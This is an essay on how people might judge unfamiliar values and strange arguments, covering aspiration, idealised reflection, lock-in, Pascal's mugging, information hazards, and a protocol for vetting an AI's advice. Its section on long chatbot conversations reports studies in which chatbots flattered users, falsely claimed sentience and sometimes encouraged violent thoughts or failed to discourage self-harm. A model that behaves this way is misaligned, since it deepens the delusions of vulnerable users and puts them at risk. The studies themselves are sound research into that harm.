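People rarely acquire values suddenly. The philosopher Agnes Callard describes a slower process that she calls aspiration. A student might take a course in classical music although she doesn't yet care much for it, because she has glimpsed some value in it and hopes to learn to love it. According to The Philosophers' Magazine's *Aspiration*, Callard rejects the assumption that such changes begin with one big decision and then happen by themselves; the student has to keep working at learning to love the music.

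The student's reason is hard to identify. She can't be acting on the full value of the music, since she doesn't yet appreciate it. If she only wanted a good mark, she would not be trying to change what she values. Callard answers that the student has a proleptic reason, which appeals to something she cares about now but stands in for a better reason that she expects to understand later. In *Proleptic Reasons*, Callard argues that such a reason does not follow from the student's current desires, because learning to value something new is different from satisfying existing values.

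Not everyone thinks a new kind of reason is necessary. The review *Eros, Interest, and Partiality* finds Callard's theory "more baffling than enlightening" and objects that her aspirants respect their pursuits without wanting to engage in them. A real student may simply enjoy a few pieces of music and want to hear more. Either way, people clearly learn to value things step by step, and they can stop if a step goes badly.

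Gradual change does not guarantee a good result, since someone could grow into the values of a violent gang in the same way. It can also lead people to an outcome they would never have agreed to. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of two people who have coffee, then dinner, and decades later share a life that neither could have imagined. The steps were transformative only in combination. Aspiration also requires some initial sense of the value, so people could not aspire to a value they had no way of representing.

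### What an idealised self would want

If people can't settle the matter using either their present or their later values, they might ask what they would value after reflecting as well as possible. The best-known description of such reflection is John Rawls's reflective equilibrium, which he named in 1971. A person compares her judgements about particular cases with her general principles, and revises whichever she is less sure of until they fit together.

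Suppose someone thinks it would be wrong to let a child drown to save an expensive suit. She also thinks it is acceptable to buy such a suit instead of giving the money to save a distant child, and that the two cases have no morally important difference. These beliefs conflict, so she could decide that she should give more to charity, or that distance matters after all. Reflective equilibrium requires her to change something, but two careful people could make different changes and both end up with consistent views.

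In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, proposed a more ambitious kind of reflection, called coherent extrapolated volition, as a goal for a superintelligent machine. The machine would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and "were more the people we wished we were". It would act only where those wishes agreed with one another.

The simplest cases involve mistakes about facts. Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A machine that gives him box B gives him what he would have asked for if he had known. For harder cases, Yudkowsky used the word "distance" to describe how difficult it would be to explain an extrapolated wish to the person as he is now. At a short distance, Fred would readily agree once he heard the explanation; at a medium distance, he would need a long education first; and at a long distance, he would find the wish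 incomprehensible. An alien value could therefore be what people themselves would want after enough improvement.

Carlsmith (2021), in *On the limits of idealized values*, imagines meeting a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light that bounce between tiny mirrors and compute something Carlsmith has no concept for. Galaxy Joe says it is a bit like happiness, but probably not conscious. Carlsmith would rather create a field of happy puppies, which galaxy Joe says would be a terrible mistake. By assumption, Carlsmith would agree if he went through the process that produced galaxy Joe. He still has to decide whether that process would give him an insight or turn him into somebody else.

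### Choosing how to idealise

Much depends on which process of reflection people use. The most natural requirement is full information, which would correct the mistake of a man who wants his puppy to be happy without knowing that it is an unconscious robot. But someone who knows all the facts may still not know how to resolve a conflict between two things he wants for their own sake. The order in which he learns the facts may also affect his final values. A persuasive novel might turn him into an egoist if he read it first, but not if he had already read other books that helped him resist it.

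People could instead use whichever process of reflection they favour now. But many are undecided, and others might favour a process that stopped them from ever discovering they were wrong. It would also be strange to let a person's opinions about how to reflect overrule all their other values without examining those opinions too.

Asking which process an idealised self would choose is circular. Carlsmith compares it to saying that the best voting system is the one that would win a vote held under the best voting system. Requiring that people approve of a process after going through it rules out very little, because a machine that brainwashed someone into caring only about paperclips could also make her grateful for the brainwashing.

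Carlsmith accepts that his plausible idealised selves may agree about much. For example, none of them would spend their lives eating as many bricks as possible, so he can be confident that doing so would be a mistake. When they disagree, he thinks he has to choose which to listen to, and that he partly creates his values by choosing.

A moral realist can say that the best process is the one that leads to the moral truth. But this doesn't help people identify that process, since they would already need to know some of the moral truth to test whether a process was leading them there.

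### Keeping present values

The simplest policy is to reject any value that people don't already share. People understand their present values and can usually tell when things are going badly by those standards. Carlsmith's puppies are a safe choice for this reason. The policy makes more sense for people with firm convictions, who might otherwise give up something precious because of the order in which they read some books. A person who is deeply unsure what matters has little to lose from open-ended reflection.

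History provides the main argument against making today's values permanent. If the people of 1700 had done this with their own values, they would have preserved wide acceptance of slavery. Most people today think that would have been a disaster, and they have no good reason to believe that moral progress ended with them. The economist Robin Hanson has accused people who worry about AI of wanting too much control over the values that steer the future. Carlsmith finds some of Hanson's critique implausible but thinks it points to a real discomfort.

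In 2021 the philosopher John Danaher proposed a field called axiological futurism, the systematic study of how values may change. He argued that it should accompany other research on the future. For example, a forecast that artificial wombs will become common is incomplete without an account of how people's views of parenthood might change. Danaher also suggested mapping the range of values that people might come to hold. Such a map would let people examine a possible value before they had adopted it or had a strong interest in defending it, though it would not show which changes were good.

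### Deferring to wiser minds

Insisting on human values might seem arrogant if another mind were wiser than any human. Bostrom (2024) extends this thought to the cosmos in *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, a draft written as a list of short claims. He thinks there is probably a "cosmic host", one or more beings whose preferences dominate the cosmos as a whole. It might consist of advanced civilisations in a vast or infinite universe, of beings simulating our world, or of gods. Its members might support something like cosmic norms, either because they developed in similar ways and so have similar values, or because they cooperate despite their differences.

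Bostrom gives several reasons why people should respect such norms. Doing so could be prudent, because powerful beings might treat people according to how they behave. Morality might partly consist of these norms. Even if it doesn't, people should still respect the wishes of others, just as a traveller strong enough to shut the window of a sleeping compartment should leave it open if the other passengers have asked for that. If there are independent moral truths, Bostrom sees no reason to expect a single species with a troubled history to know them better than beings who surpass it in nearly every other kind of knowledge.

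His proposal requires that advanced beings exist elsewhere, that they share or coordinate some preferences, that people have a reason to follow those preferences, and that somebody on Earth can discover what they are. Even if each of these claims had a 70% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four were true would be only about 24%. Coordination is especially doubtful because a message between galaxies could take millions of years to arrive. Some civilisations might also not want to influence anyone else.

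Power is also a poor sign of moral authority. If the host could enforce its rules without giving anything up, obeying it might be sensible in the way that obeying a dictator is. *God the Cosmic Host and AI Creation* (2024) observes that the idea has a familiar religious form. The paper endorses Bostrom's hopes for a superhuman future, and argues that the host functions as God and that trusting in such a future while doubting that superhuman intelligence already exists is incoherent. That argument supports the host's existence more than its goodness.

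The most practical difficulty is that nobody has heard from the host, whereas the passengers on the train can say what they want. Bostrom acknowledges that people may be able to learn the host's moral opinions only by thinking about morality themselves. He suggests imagining how a question would look to beings with other origins, and keeping options open until people can communicate with the host or come closer to knowing what it knows. For now, deferring to the host would mostly mean reflecting and waiting. People could defer more directly to a machine on Earth, but they would first need evidence that it was wise about values. Neither its track record in science nor its ability to persuade them would provide that evidence.

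### Widening experience or waiting

People can try an unfamiliar value on a small scale before deciding whether to adopt or reject it. A few volunteers might live by it for a year, or a town might run one of its institutions according to it, while everyone else carries on as before. The participants could learn things that no description would have taught them, as a music student does, and others could compare them with people who hadn't changed. The comparison matters because small changes can add up to a large one without anyone objecting to any of them.

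In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), the philosopher William MacAskill argues for a world that explores different moral views in this way. He wants to avoid lock-in, in which one set of values becomes so entrenched that nobody can change it. He also discusses a "long reflection", a period in which humanity, safe from catastrophe, works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. He admits that this is paradoxical, because people might have to make some institutions, such as free debate, permanent to stop anyone from making everything else permanent.

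Whether lock-in is possible depends partly on technology. In his 2025 essay *Persistent Path-Dependence*, MacAskill argues that advanced AI could enforce a set of rules indefinitely, since machines don't age and can keep exact copies of their instructions. Bostrom also thinks that permanent, global lock-in may be becoming possible for the first time, for example through automatic censorship and the use of lie detectors against dissent. He warns that people might not recognise the decisive moment, because its effects may not show until some time later.

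People might not come to agree just because they have more time. In another essay from 2025, *Convergence and Compromise*, Fin Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that most people would come to share the right values even in a society that could reflect much better than ours. Carlsmith's argument gives one reason for this doubt, since people who start from different values and reflect in different ways may end up further apart. People who still disagreed could make bargains that gave each group much of what it wanted.

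Waiting can also do harm. If adopting an unfamiliar value would make people realize they are doing something terrible, their victims keep suffering while they deliberate. A delay can also become permanent, as Bostrom points out about pauses in AI development. A company with a year's lead that stops for six months to check its safety measures can't pause indefinitely, because its rivals will eventually catch up. A six-month worldwide ban, however, might create agencies and public attitudes that keep it going. Similarly, a council set up to guard against hasty moral change might find reasons never to approve any.

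### What a review is worth

A simple calculation with invented numbers shows when waiting for a review is better than adopting a value at once. Suppose there is a 0.3 chance that an unfamiliar value is an insight worth +10 and a 0.7 chance that it is drift worth −10. Keeping present values is worth 0. The expected value of adopting the new one immediately is

0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−10) = −4

Now suppose that a group reviews the value first, and that people adopt it only if the group approves. The group is right 80% of the time, so it approves 80% of insights and 20% of drift:

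0.3 × 0.8 × 10 + 0.7 × 0.2 × (−10) = +1.0

The review makes adoption a good bet when it would otherwise be a bad one. But suppose the reviewers have begun to share the value while studying it, or have heard about it only from its supporters, and so approve drift half the time. The expected value then falls to −1.1, which is worse than keeping present values. The table compares these policies with two others.

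| Policy | Insights adopted | Drift adopted | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adopt now | 100% | 100% | −4.0 |
| Keep present values | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Review that is right 80% of the time | 80% | 20% | +1.0 |
| Review that approves drift half the time | 80% | 50% | −1.1 |
| Longer review that approves every insight but still half of all drift | 100% | 50% | −0.5 |
| Two independent reviews, each right 80% of the time, that must both approve | 64% | 4% | +1.6 |

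The longer review in the table recognises every insight, but it still does more harm than good because the extra time has not removed its bias towards drift. Adding a second, independent review helps much more, although it means rejecting more insights. If the second group copied the first, the result would stay at +1.0. A review's independence therefore matters more than its length, at least when the main danger is that the value being judged will influence the reviewers. Extra time is more useful when reviewers make mistakes through haste or ignorance.

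It also matters whether people can reverse a change. If they could notice drift quickly and undo it, so that the loss was 1 instead of 10, the expected result of adopting the value at once would be +2.3. That would be a strong argument for small trials, but people often can't see drift while it is happening to them. If the change were permanent, the loss from drift could be far greater than 10, and even the review that is right 80% of the time might not be good enough.

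The calculation assumes there is a fact about whether the value is an insight or drift. A realist will say the moral truth decides this. On Carlsmith's view, it may depend on which process of reflection people choose to trust, and two processes could lead to opposite verdicts on the same change. In that case, no reviewer could be 80% accurate until people had chosen which process defines accuracy.

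Independent reviewers may be hard to find, because people who have never lived by a value may not understand it, and those who have adopted it are likely to judge it by its own standards. The most useful witnesses may be people who lived by the value for a time and then gave it up, together with others who tried it and kept it. Before a trial begins, a community could also write down which results would make it stop, and give people who are not taking part the power to stop it.

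## Keeping strange arguments from doing harm

Careful people can act on a bad argument because they check each step but never ask how likely the steps are to be true together. Suppose an argument has twenty steps, and each is 95% likely to be true if the ones before it are. A reader who takes them one at a time will probably accept them all. But the chance that all twenty are true is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. For that chance to reach 90%, each step would have to be about 99.5% likely, and few people can tell a 95% step from a 99.5% step by reading it.

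The conclusion might be true even if one of the steps is false. If the reader would otherwise have given it a 5% chance, she should now give it about 39%, which is the 36% plus 5% of the remaining 64%. The argument has made a strange idea much more plausible, but doing something dangerous because of it would still be reckless.

People who dislike an idea can misuse the same calculation by dividing the case for it into ten steps, giving each a 70% chance, and claiming that the idea has less than a 3% chance of being right. This is a mistake if the later steps become more likely once the earlier ones are true, or if there are other good reasons to believe the idea.

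### When the argument is less certain than its answer

Errors matter most when an argument concludes that something is almost certain or almost impossible. Suppose a report says that an experiment has a one-in-a-billion chance of causing a catastrophe. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that this is only the chance of a catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. The full chance is

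P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | ¬A) P(¬A)

Here X means that the catastrophe happens, A means that the argument is sound, and ¬A means that it is flawed. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe if it is, the sum is

0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.00001

The risk is therefore about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times the report's figure. Nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw, so making the report's calculation more precise would barely change the estimate.

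A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal faced as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They divide the possible flaws into errors of theory, model and calculation. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, but his theory was incomplete because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat. The designers of a hydrogen bomb that the United States tested in 1954 understood the physics, but their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they expected. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 through an error of calculation, because one program used imperial units and another was written for metric ones.

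Ord and colleagues also examine the safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator. Some physicists had wondered whether it could create a kind of matter that would gradually convert the whole Earth into more of itself. An influential analysis put the risk below 2 in a billion per year, using an argument with about 30 steps. If each step had even a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing an error, the chance of an error somewhere in the argument would be about 0.3%.

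The argument in the safety case was unsound, although its conclusion seems to have been right. It relied on the fact that natural collisions in space had not destroyed the Moon or the visible stars. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people would find themselves on a surviving planet however dangerous such collisions were, because a destroyed planet has no observers. When they allowed for this, they still got a risk below one in a trillion per year.

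The formula's weak point is its estimate of the risk if the argument is flawed, which is usually a guess. If that risk were also one in a billion, the possibility of a flaw wouldn't change the overall estimate. The formula can therefore show that someone is too confident in a figure, but it can't supply a reliable replacement. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) gives the extreme case of a physicist who spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster, though nobody has ever had good reason to be that sure of not having made a mistake.

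The published safety analysis for that collider took a better approach and gave no number. It argued that any black holes would evaporate, that any that lasted would probably keep their electric charge, and that if they could both last and lose their charge, similar ones made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can see. Each argument offers some protection if the ones before it fail, whereas a chain of twenty steps fails if any step does.

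### Pascal's mugging

People who accept that they might be wrong about almost anything can't give even absurd claims a probability of zero. This lets anyone manipulate them by attaching high enough stakes to an absurd claim. Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem "Pascal's mugging" in 2007. The EA Forum's *Pascal's mugging* recounts his version, in which a mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of people.

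*Pascal's mugging* (Bostrom, 2009) turns the threat into an offer. A mugger who has forgotten his gun asks the mathematician Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to repay him by magic. Pascal thinks there is a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance that the man has magic powers and will keep his word. The money in the wallet is worth one happy day to Pascal, and the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. Multiplying the offer by its probability gives an expected 100 happy days, a net gain of 99. Pascal can't find a mistake in this reasoning, so he hands over the wallet.

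Baumann (2009), in *Counting on numbers*, replies that Pascal may believe the promise less as the promised sum grows. If every tenfold increase in the reward made the promise ten times less believable, the mugger would gain nothing by naming a bigger number. Pascal would need a reason for his belief to fall that quickly. Robin Hanson suggested that because very few people can ever be in a position to affect a vast number of others, a claim to be one of them should start with a correspondingly low probability. According to Wikipedia's *Pascal's mugging*, Yudkowsky objected that this could also penalise claims that are likely enough to deserve attention.

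Other replies work only in some versions of the story. Committing in advance to ignore all threats gives muggers less reason to make them, but *Pascal's Mugging as an epistemic problem* notes that this doesn't help against offers. In Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022), a friend advises Pascal to allow for mistakes in his estimates of expected value, and they work out how far this would protect him.

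Ord and colleagues consider a similar worry, that their formula might forbid people to do anything, even drop a pencil. They reply that if there is no plausible way for a dropped pencil to destroy the world, not dropping it seems just as likely to do so, and the two risks cancel. Pascal could likewise imagine a magician who rewards people for keeping their wallets. But the mugger insists that his word is at least slight evidence, and if he is right, the two possibilities don't quite cancel.

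In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, a mugger asks a descendant of Pascal to buy him a pint. His argument relies on the minute chance that an everyday action will affect the long-term future of humanity, so it doesn't require magic.

None of this is a reason to dismiss every warning about a large disaster. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) cites the engineers who warned NASA about the space shuttle Challenger before its fatal launch in 1986. They had no large statistical trials to support their warning, and NASA overruled them. The paper argues that worries about AI are not a case of Pascal's mugging, because the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny.

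One way to tell the cases apart is to ask what would change if the stakes were a thousand times smaller. The mugger's offer would then be worth a tenth of a happy day in expectation, so Pascal should keep his wallet. NASA would still have had good reason to delay the launch if the flight had risked one life instead of seven.

### Refusing to be convinced

Most people would refuse the mugger without being able to say what is wrong with his argument. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2013), in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, defends refusing in such cases. A friend had complained to him that job applicants lacked the basic skill of believing a valid argument when they heard one, but Alexander thinks most people are better off without that skill.

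He had read unorthodox histories of the ancient world, such as Immanuel Velikovsky's, and found them completely convincing. Then he read the rebuttals and found those convincing too, and so on through several rounds. He concluded that he couldn't judge arguments in this field. If false arguments convince him as often as true ones, being convinced is no evidence that an argument is right, and he should go on believing what most historians believe. He adds that even the smartest people he knows don't live by Pascal's mugging, though none of them has refuted it to his satisfaction.

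This is good advice for subjects where people can't test their beliefs and clever cranks are common. It also suits anyone talking to a machine that can argue more persuasively than champion debaters. It would be poor advice for an electrician who has just heard a convincing argument that a wire is live, because she can test the wire.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, is more concerned with people who convince themselves. He writes that "if your arguments can justify anything, then your arguments imply nothing." *Galaxy brain resistance*, a LessWrong post about his essay of that name, quotes his definition of the term, which is how hard it is to use a style of thinking to justify whatever one had already decided to do for other reasons.

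Suppose an engineer wants a well-paid job at a company whose work she considers dangerous. She reasons that somebody else would take the job if she didn't, that she can make the company more careful from the inside, and that she can give part of her salary to charity. Each of these might be true, but the same reasoning would justify a job at almost any harmful company, so it is little help in judging this one. Buterin recommends firm moral rules that clever arguments can't override, and avoiding incentives that distort one's thinking. He advises people who want to make AI safer not to work for companies that are speeding up the most advanced, fully autonomous systems.

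Such caution would also have rejected some true and important ideas. Bostrom gives the example of a slaveholding society where complete abolition is a radical idea. A citizen who distrusted radical arguments and believed what most respectable people believed would have gone on supporting slavery. Buterin's rules are no safer than the morality of the person who chooses them. A slaveholder with a firm rule against stealing might have counted helping a slave escape as theft.

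The objection is a much stronger reason not to ignore an argument than it is to act on the argument at once. It is also stronger against rules that protect existing customs than against rules that forbid serious harm. Abolitionists mostly wanted people to stop doing something terrible. An argument for doing something terrible for the sake of a greater good deserves more suspicion, because if it is wrong, the harm will have been for nothing.

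### Harm from true ideas

A sound argument can do harm too. *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk from spreading true information that may cause harm or help someone cause it. A detailed weapon design is an obvious example, but a general idea can be enough. A physicist who hears that a fission reaction could power a bomb may be able to work out the rest. Even when an idea is already public, discussing it can draw the attention of people who might misuse it.

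True information can also do harm when combined with false beliefs. Bostrom imagines a man who does whatever a certain scripture commands, but doesn't know that it tells him to drink sea water. Anyone who tells him about this passage may make him ill. Similarly, people could act disastrously on a correct insight from a machine because they were mistaken about something else.

Learning about bad reasoning carries a similar risk, because people can use what they learn to explain away every objection to their own views. For example, someone who has heard of Pascal's mugging may wrongly dismiss an engineer's warning about an accident as a case of it.

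Bostrom lists these hazards but doesn't try to measure how common or serious they are. He also warns that clumsy secrecy can backfire. *Spycatcher*, a rather dull book by a former British intelligence officer, became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher's government tried to ban it. A group that discovers a dangerous idea may therefore do better to keep quiet than to announce that it has a secret.

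### Long conversations with chatbots

Bostrom's definition leaves out convincing falsehoods, which some people seem to have come to believe during long conversations with chatbots. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the chat logs of 19 people who had been psychologically harmed by chatbots, according to them or their families. One of the 19 discussed supposed discoveries in mathematics and physics with a chatbot, then tried to found a church. Another died by suicide while exchanging messages with a chatbot.

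The standard psychiatric definition of a delusion is a belief that doesn't change in the light of conflicting evidence, so a belief isn't a delusion just because it is strange. Moore and colleagues used a language model to label 391,562 messages between users and chatbots, and checked a sample of the labels by hand. They found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbots flattered users or agreed with them too readily in more than 80% of their replies, and misrepresented themselves as sentient in 21.2%. When users expressed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases.

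These figures come from 19 unusual cases. Many participants came from a support group, and Moore and colleagues left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group, so they couldn't tell how often chatbots contribute to delusions, or whether the same people would have become deluded anyway. Claims that the chatbot was sentient were more common in longer conversations, but these claims might have kept people talking, or people who talked for longer might have prompted more of the claims.

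The clinical evidence that Moore and colleagues cite is also limited. One group of psychiatrists described a single person's delusional experience with a chatbot. Another searched a large number of psychiatric case notes and found 38 patients for whom a chatbot may have played a harmful role. These reports are a good reason to investigate, but they can't show how large the risk is.

*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) measured the chatbots' side of these conversations more carefully. It gave other models 589 stretches of real conversation from 18 of these users. Each model read the conversation up to one of the user's messages and wrote the next reply. A second model judged whether the reply showed any of 16 kinds of behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. The table gives the percentage of replies that did so in three of the groups.

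| Source of the replies | Linked to delusions | Claiming a relationship with the user | Facilitating harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original conversations | 86.2% | 67.0% | 11.7% |
| GPT-4o | 50.3% | 36.0% | 6.7% |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 70.0% | 53.4% | 11.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 15.6% | 11.1% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 11.2% | 7.1% | 0.0% |

GPT-4o wrote most of the original replies but did much better the second time. Moore and colleagues expected this because they had chosen harmful conversations, which would include some of the model's worst replies. The fairest measure of OpenAI's progress is therefore the fall from 50.3% to 15.6%, not from 86.2%. Newer and larger models were not always better. For example, GPT-4o did worse than the older GPT-4 Turbo, which scored 32.3%.

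Models also behaved worse when given more of the earlier conversation. With 350 extra earlier messages, they failed to discourage self-harm after a user expressed suicidal thoughts 41.1% of the time, up from 30.0%. This suggests that a chatbot's continued agreement in a long conversation is poor evidence for an idea, and that a model without that history may give a more honest opinion.

The study measured what models wrote, not harm to people. The users' messages came from old transcripts, so the study can't show whether a better reply would have made anyone less deluded. The model that judged the replies may also have made mistakes. In the earlier study, a different model with the same instructions matched people's labels about 78% of the time.

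### Considering an idea without acting on it too soon

People can take a strange argument seriously and still limit the damage if it is wrong. Suppose an AI system advises a government to release a foreign beetle that eats a weed clogging the country's rivers. The argument is long, and the government's biologists can't follow all of it. They could deal with it in five stages. Evidence supports two of these, having others re-derive the argument and testing its consequences, while the other three are only sensible advice.

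Before studying the argument, the biologists write down how likely they think it is that the beetle would be safe, and what would make them abandon the plan, such as the beetle eating any crop. If the argument turns out to be flawed, their earlier estimate is a reasonable starting point for judging the remaining risk, but they may not remember it accurately unless they wrote it down. Written stopping conditions also make it harder for them to explain away a bad result once they have grown fond of the idea. They seem to lose nothing by doing this, but the case for it rests on common sense.

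Next, another group uses the same data to try to work out whether the beetle is safe, without reading the AI's argument or talking to the AI. Ord and colleagues consider replication the most effective way to remove many kinds of error, and they recommend a "red team" that tries to show the danger is real. Their evidence comes from cases such as the flaw that Tegmark and Bostrom found, not from controlled experiments.

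Suppose the AI's argument has a 10% chance of being flawed, and that the second group would notice 80% of flaws and never reject a sound argument. If the group finds nothing wrong, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2%. If the group had read the argument first and been persuaded to accept most of the flaws, so that it noticed only 20% of them, the chance would fall only to about 8%. When no human group can reproduce the reasoning, a separately built AI might try, but it could make the same mistakes as the first if both had learned from similar data.

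The biologists also test any implications of the argument that they can check. Ord and colleagues give the example of a theory about rare disasters that also predicts how often smaller ones happen, which people can compare with the record. The AI's argument might imply that the beetles will starve on any plant except the weed, and the biologists could test this in a sealed greenhouse. This stage has the strongest support, because scientists have long exposed bad theories by testing their predictions. A failed prediction would be a good reason to stop, but a successful one would show only that the beetles starved on the plants in the greenhouse. Arguments about values often have no consequences that can be tested in this way.

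While this is going on, anyone may discuss the plan, defend it or try to improve it, but nobody may release a beetle. People who keep considering an idea separate from acting on it can explore it as freely as Alexander's friend would wish, without having to refute it to be safe from it. No study shows that people can keep the two separate for long, and the results of the chatbot study may be a sign that they sometimes can't. The biologists could make the separation easier by giving the decision to people who don't spend their days discussing the plan. But if the weed is killing fish, more may die while the biologists wait.

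If the plan survives all this, the government should start with a step it can undo, such as releasing sterile beetles, which will die without offspring. As with small trials of an unfamiliar value, a mistake does far less harm if people can reverse it, though they still have to notice it in time. Sterile beetles also can't show what a breeding population would do after ten years. At some point the government would have to release beetles it could never recall, and it should require much better evidence for that than for the trial.
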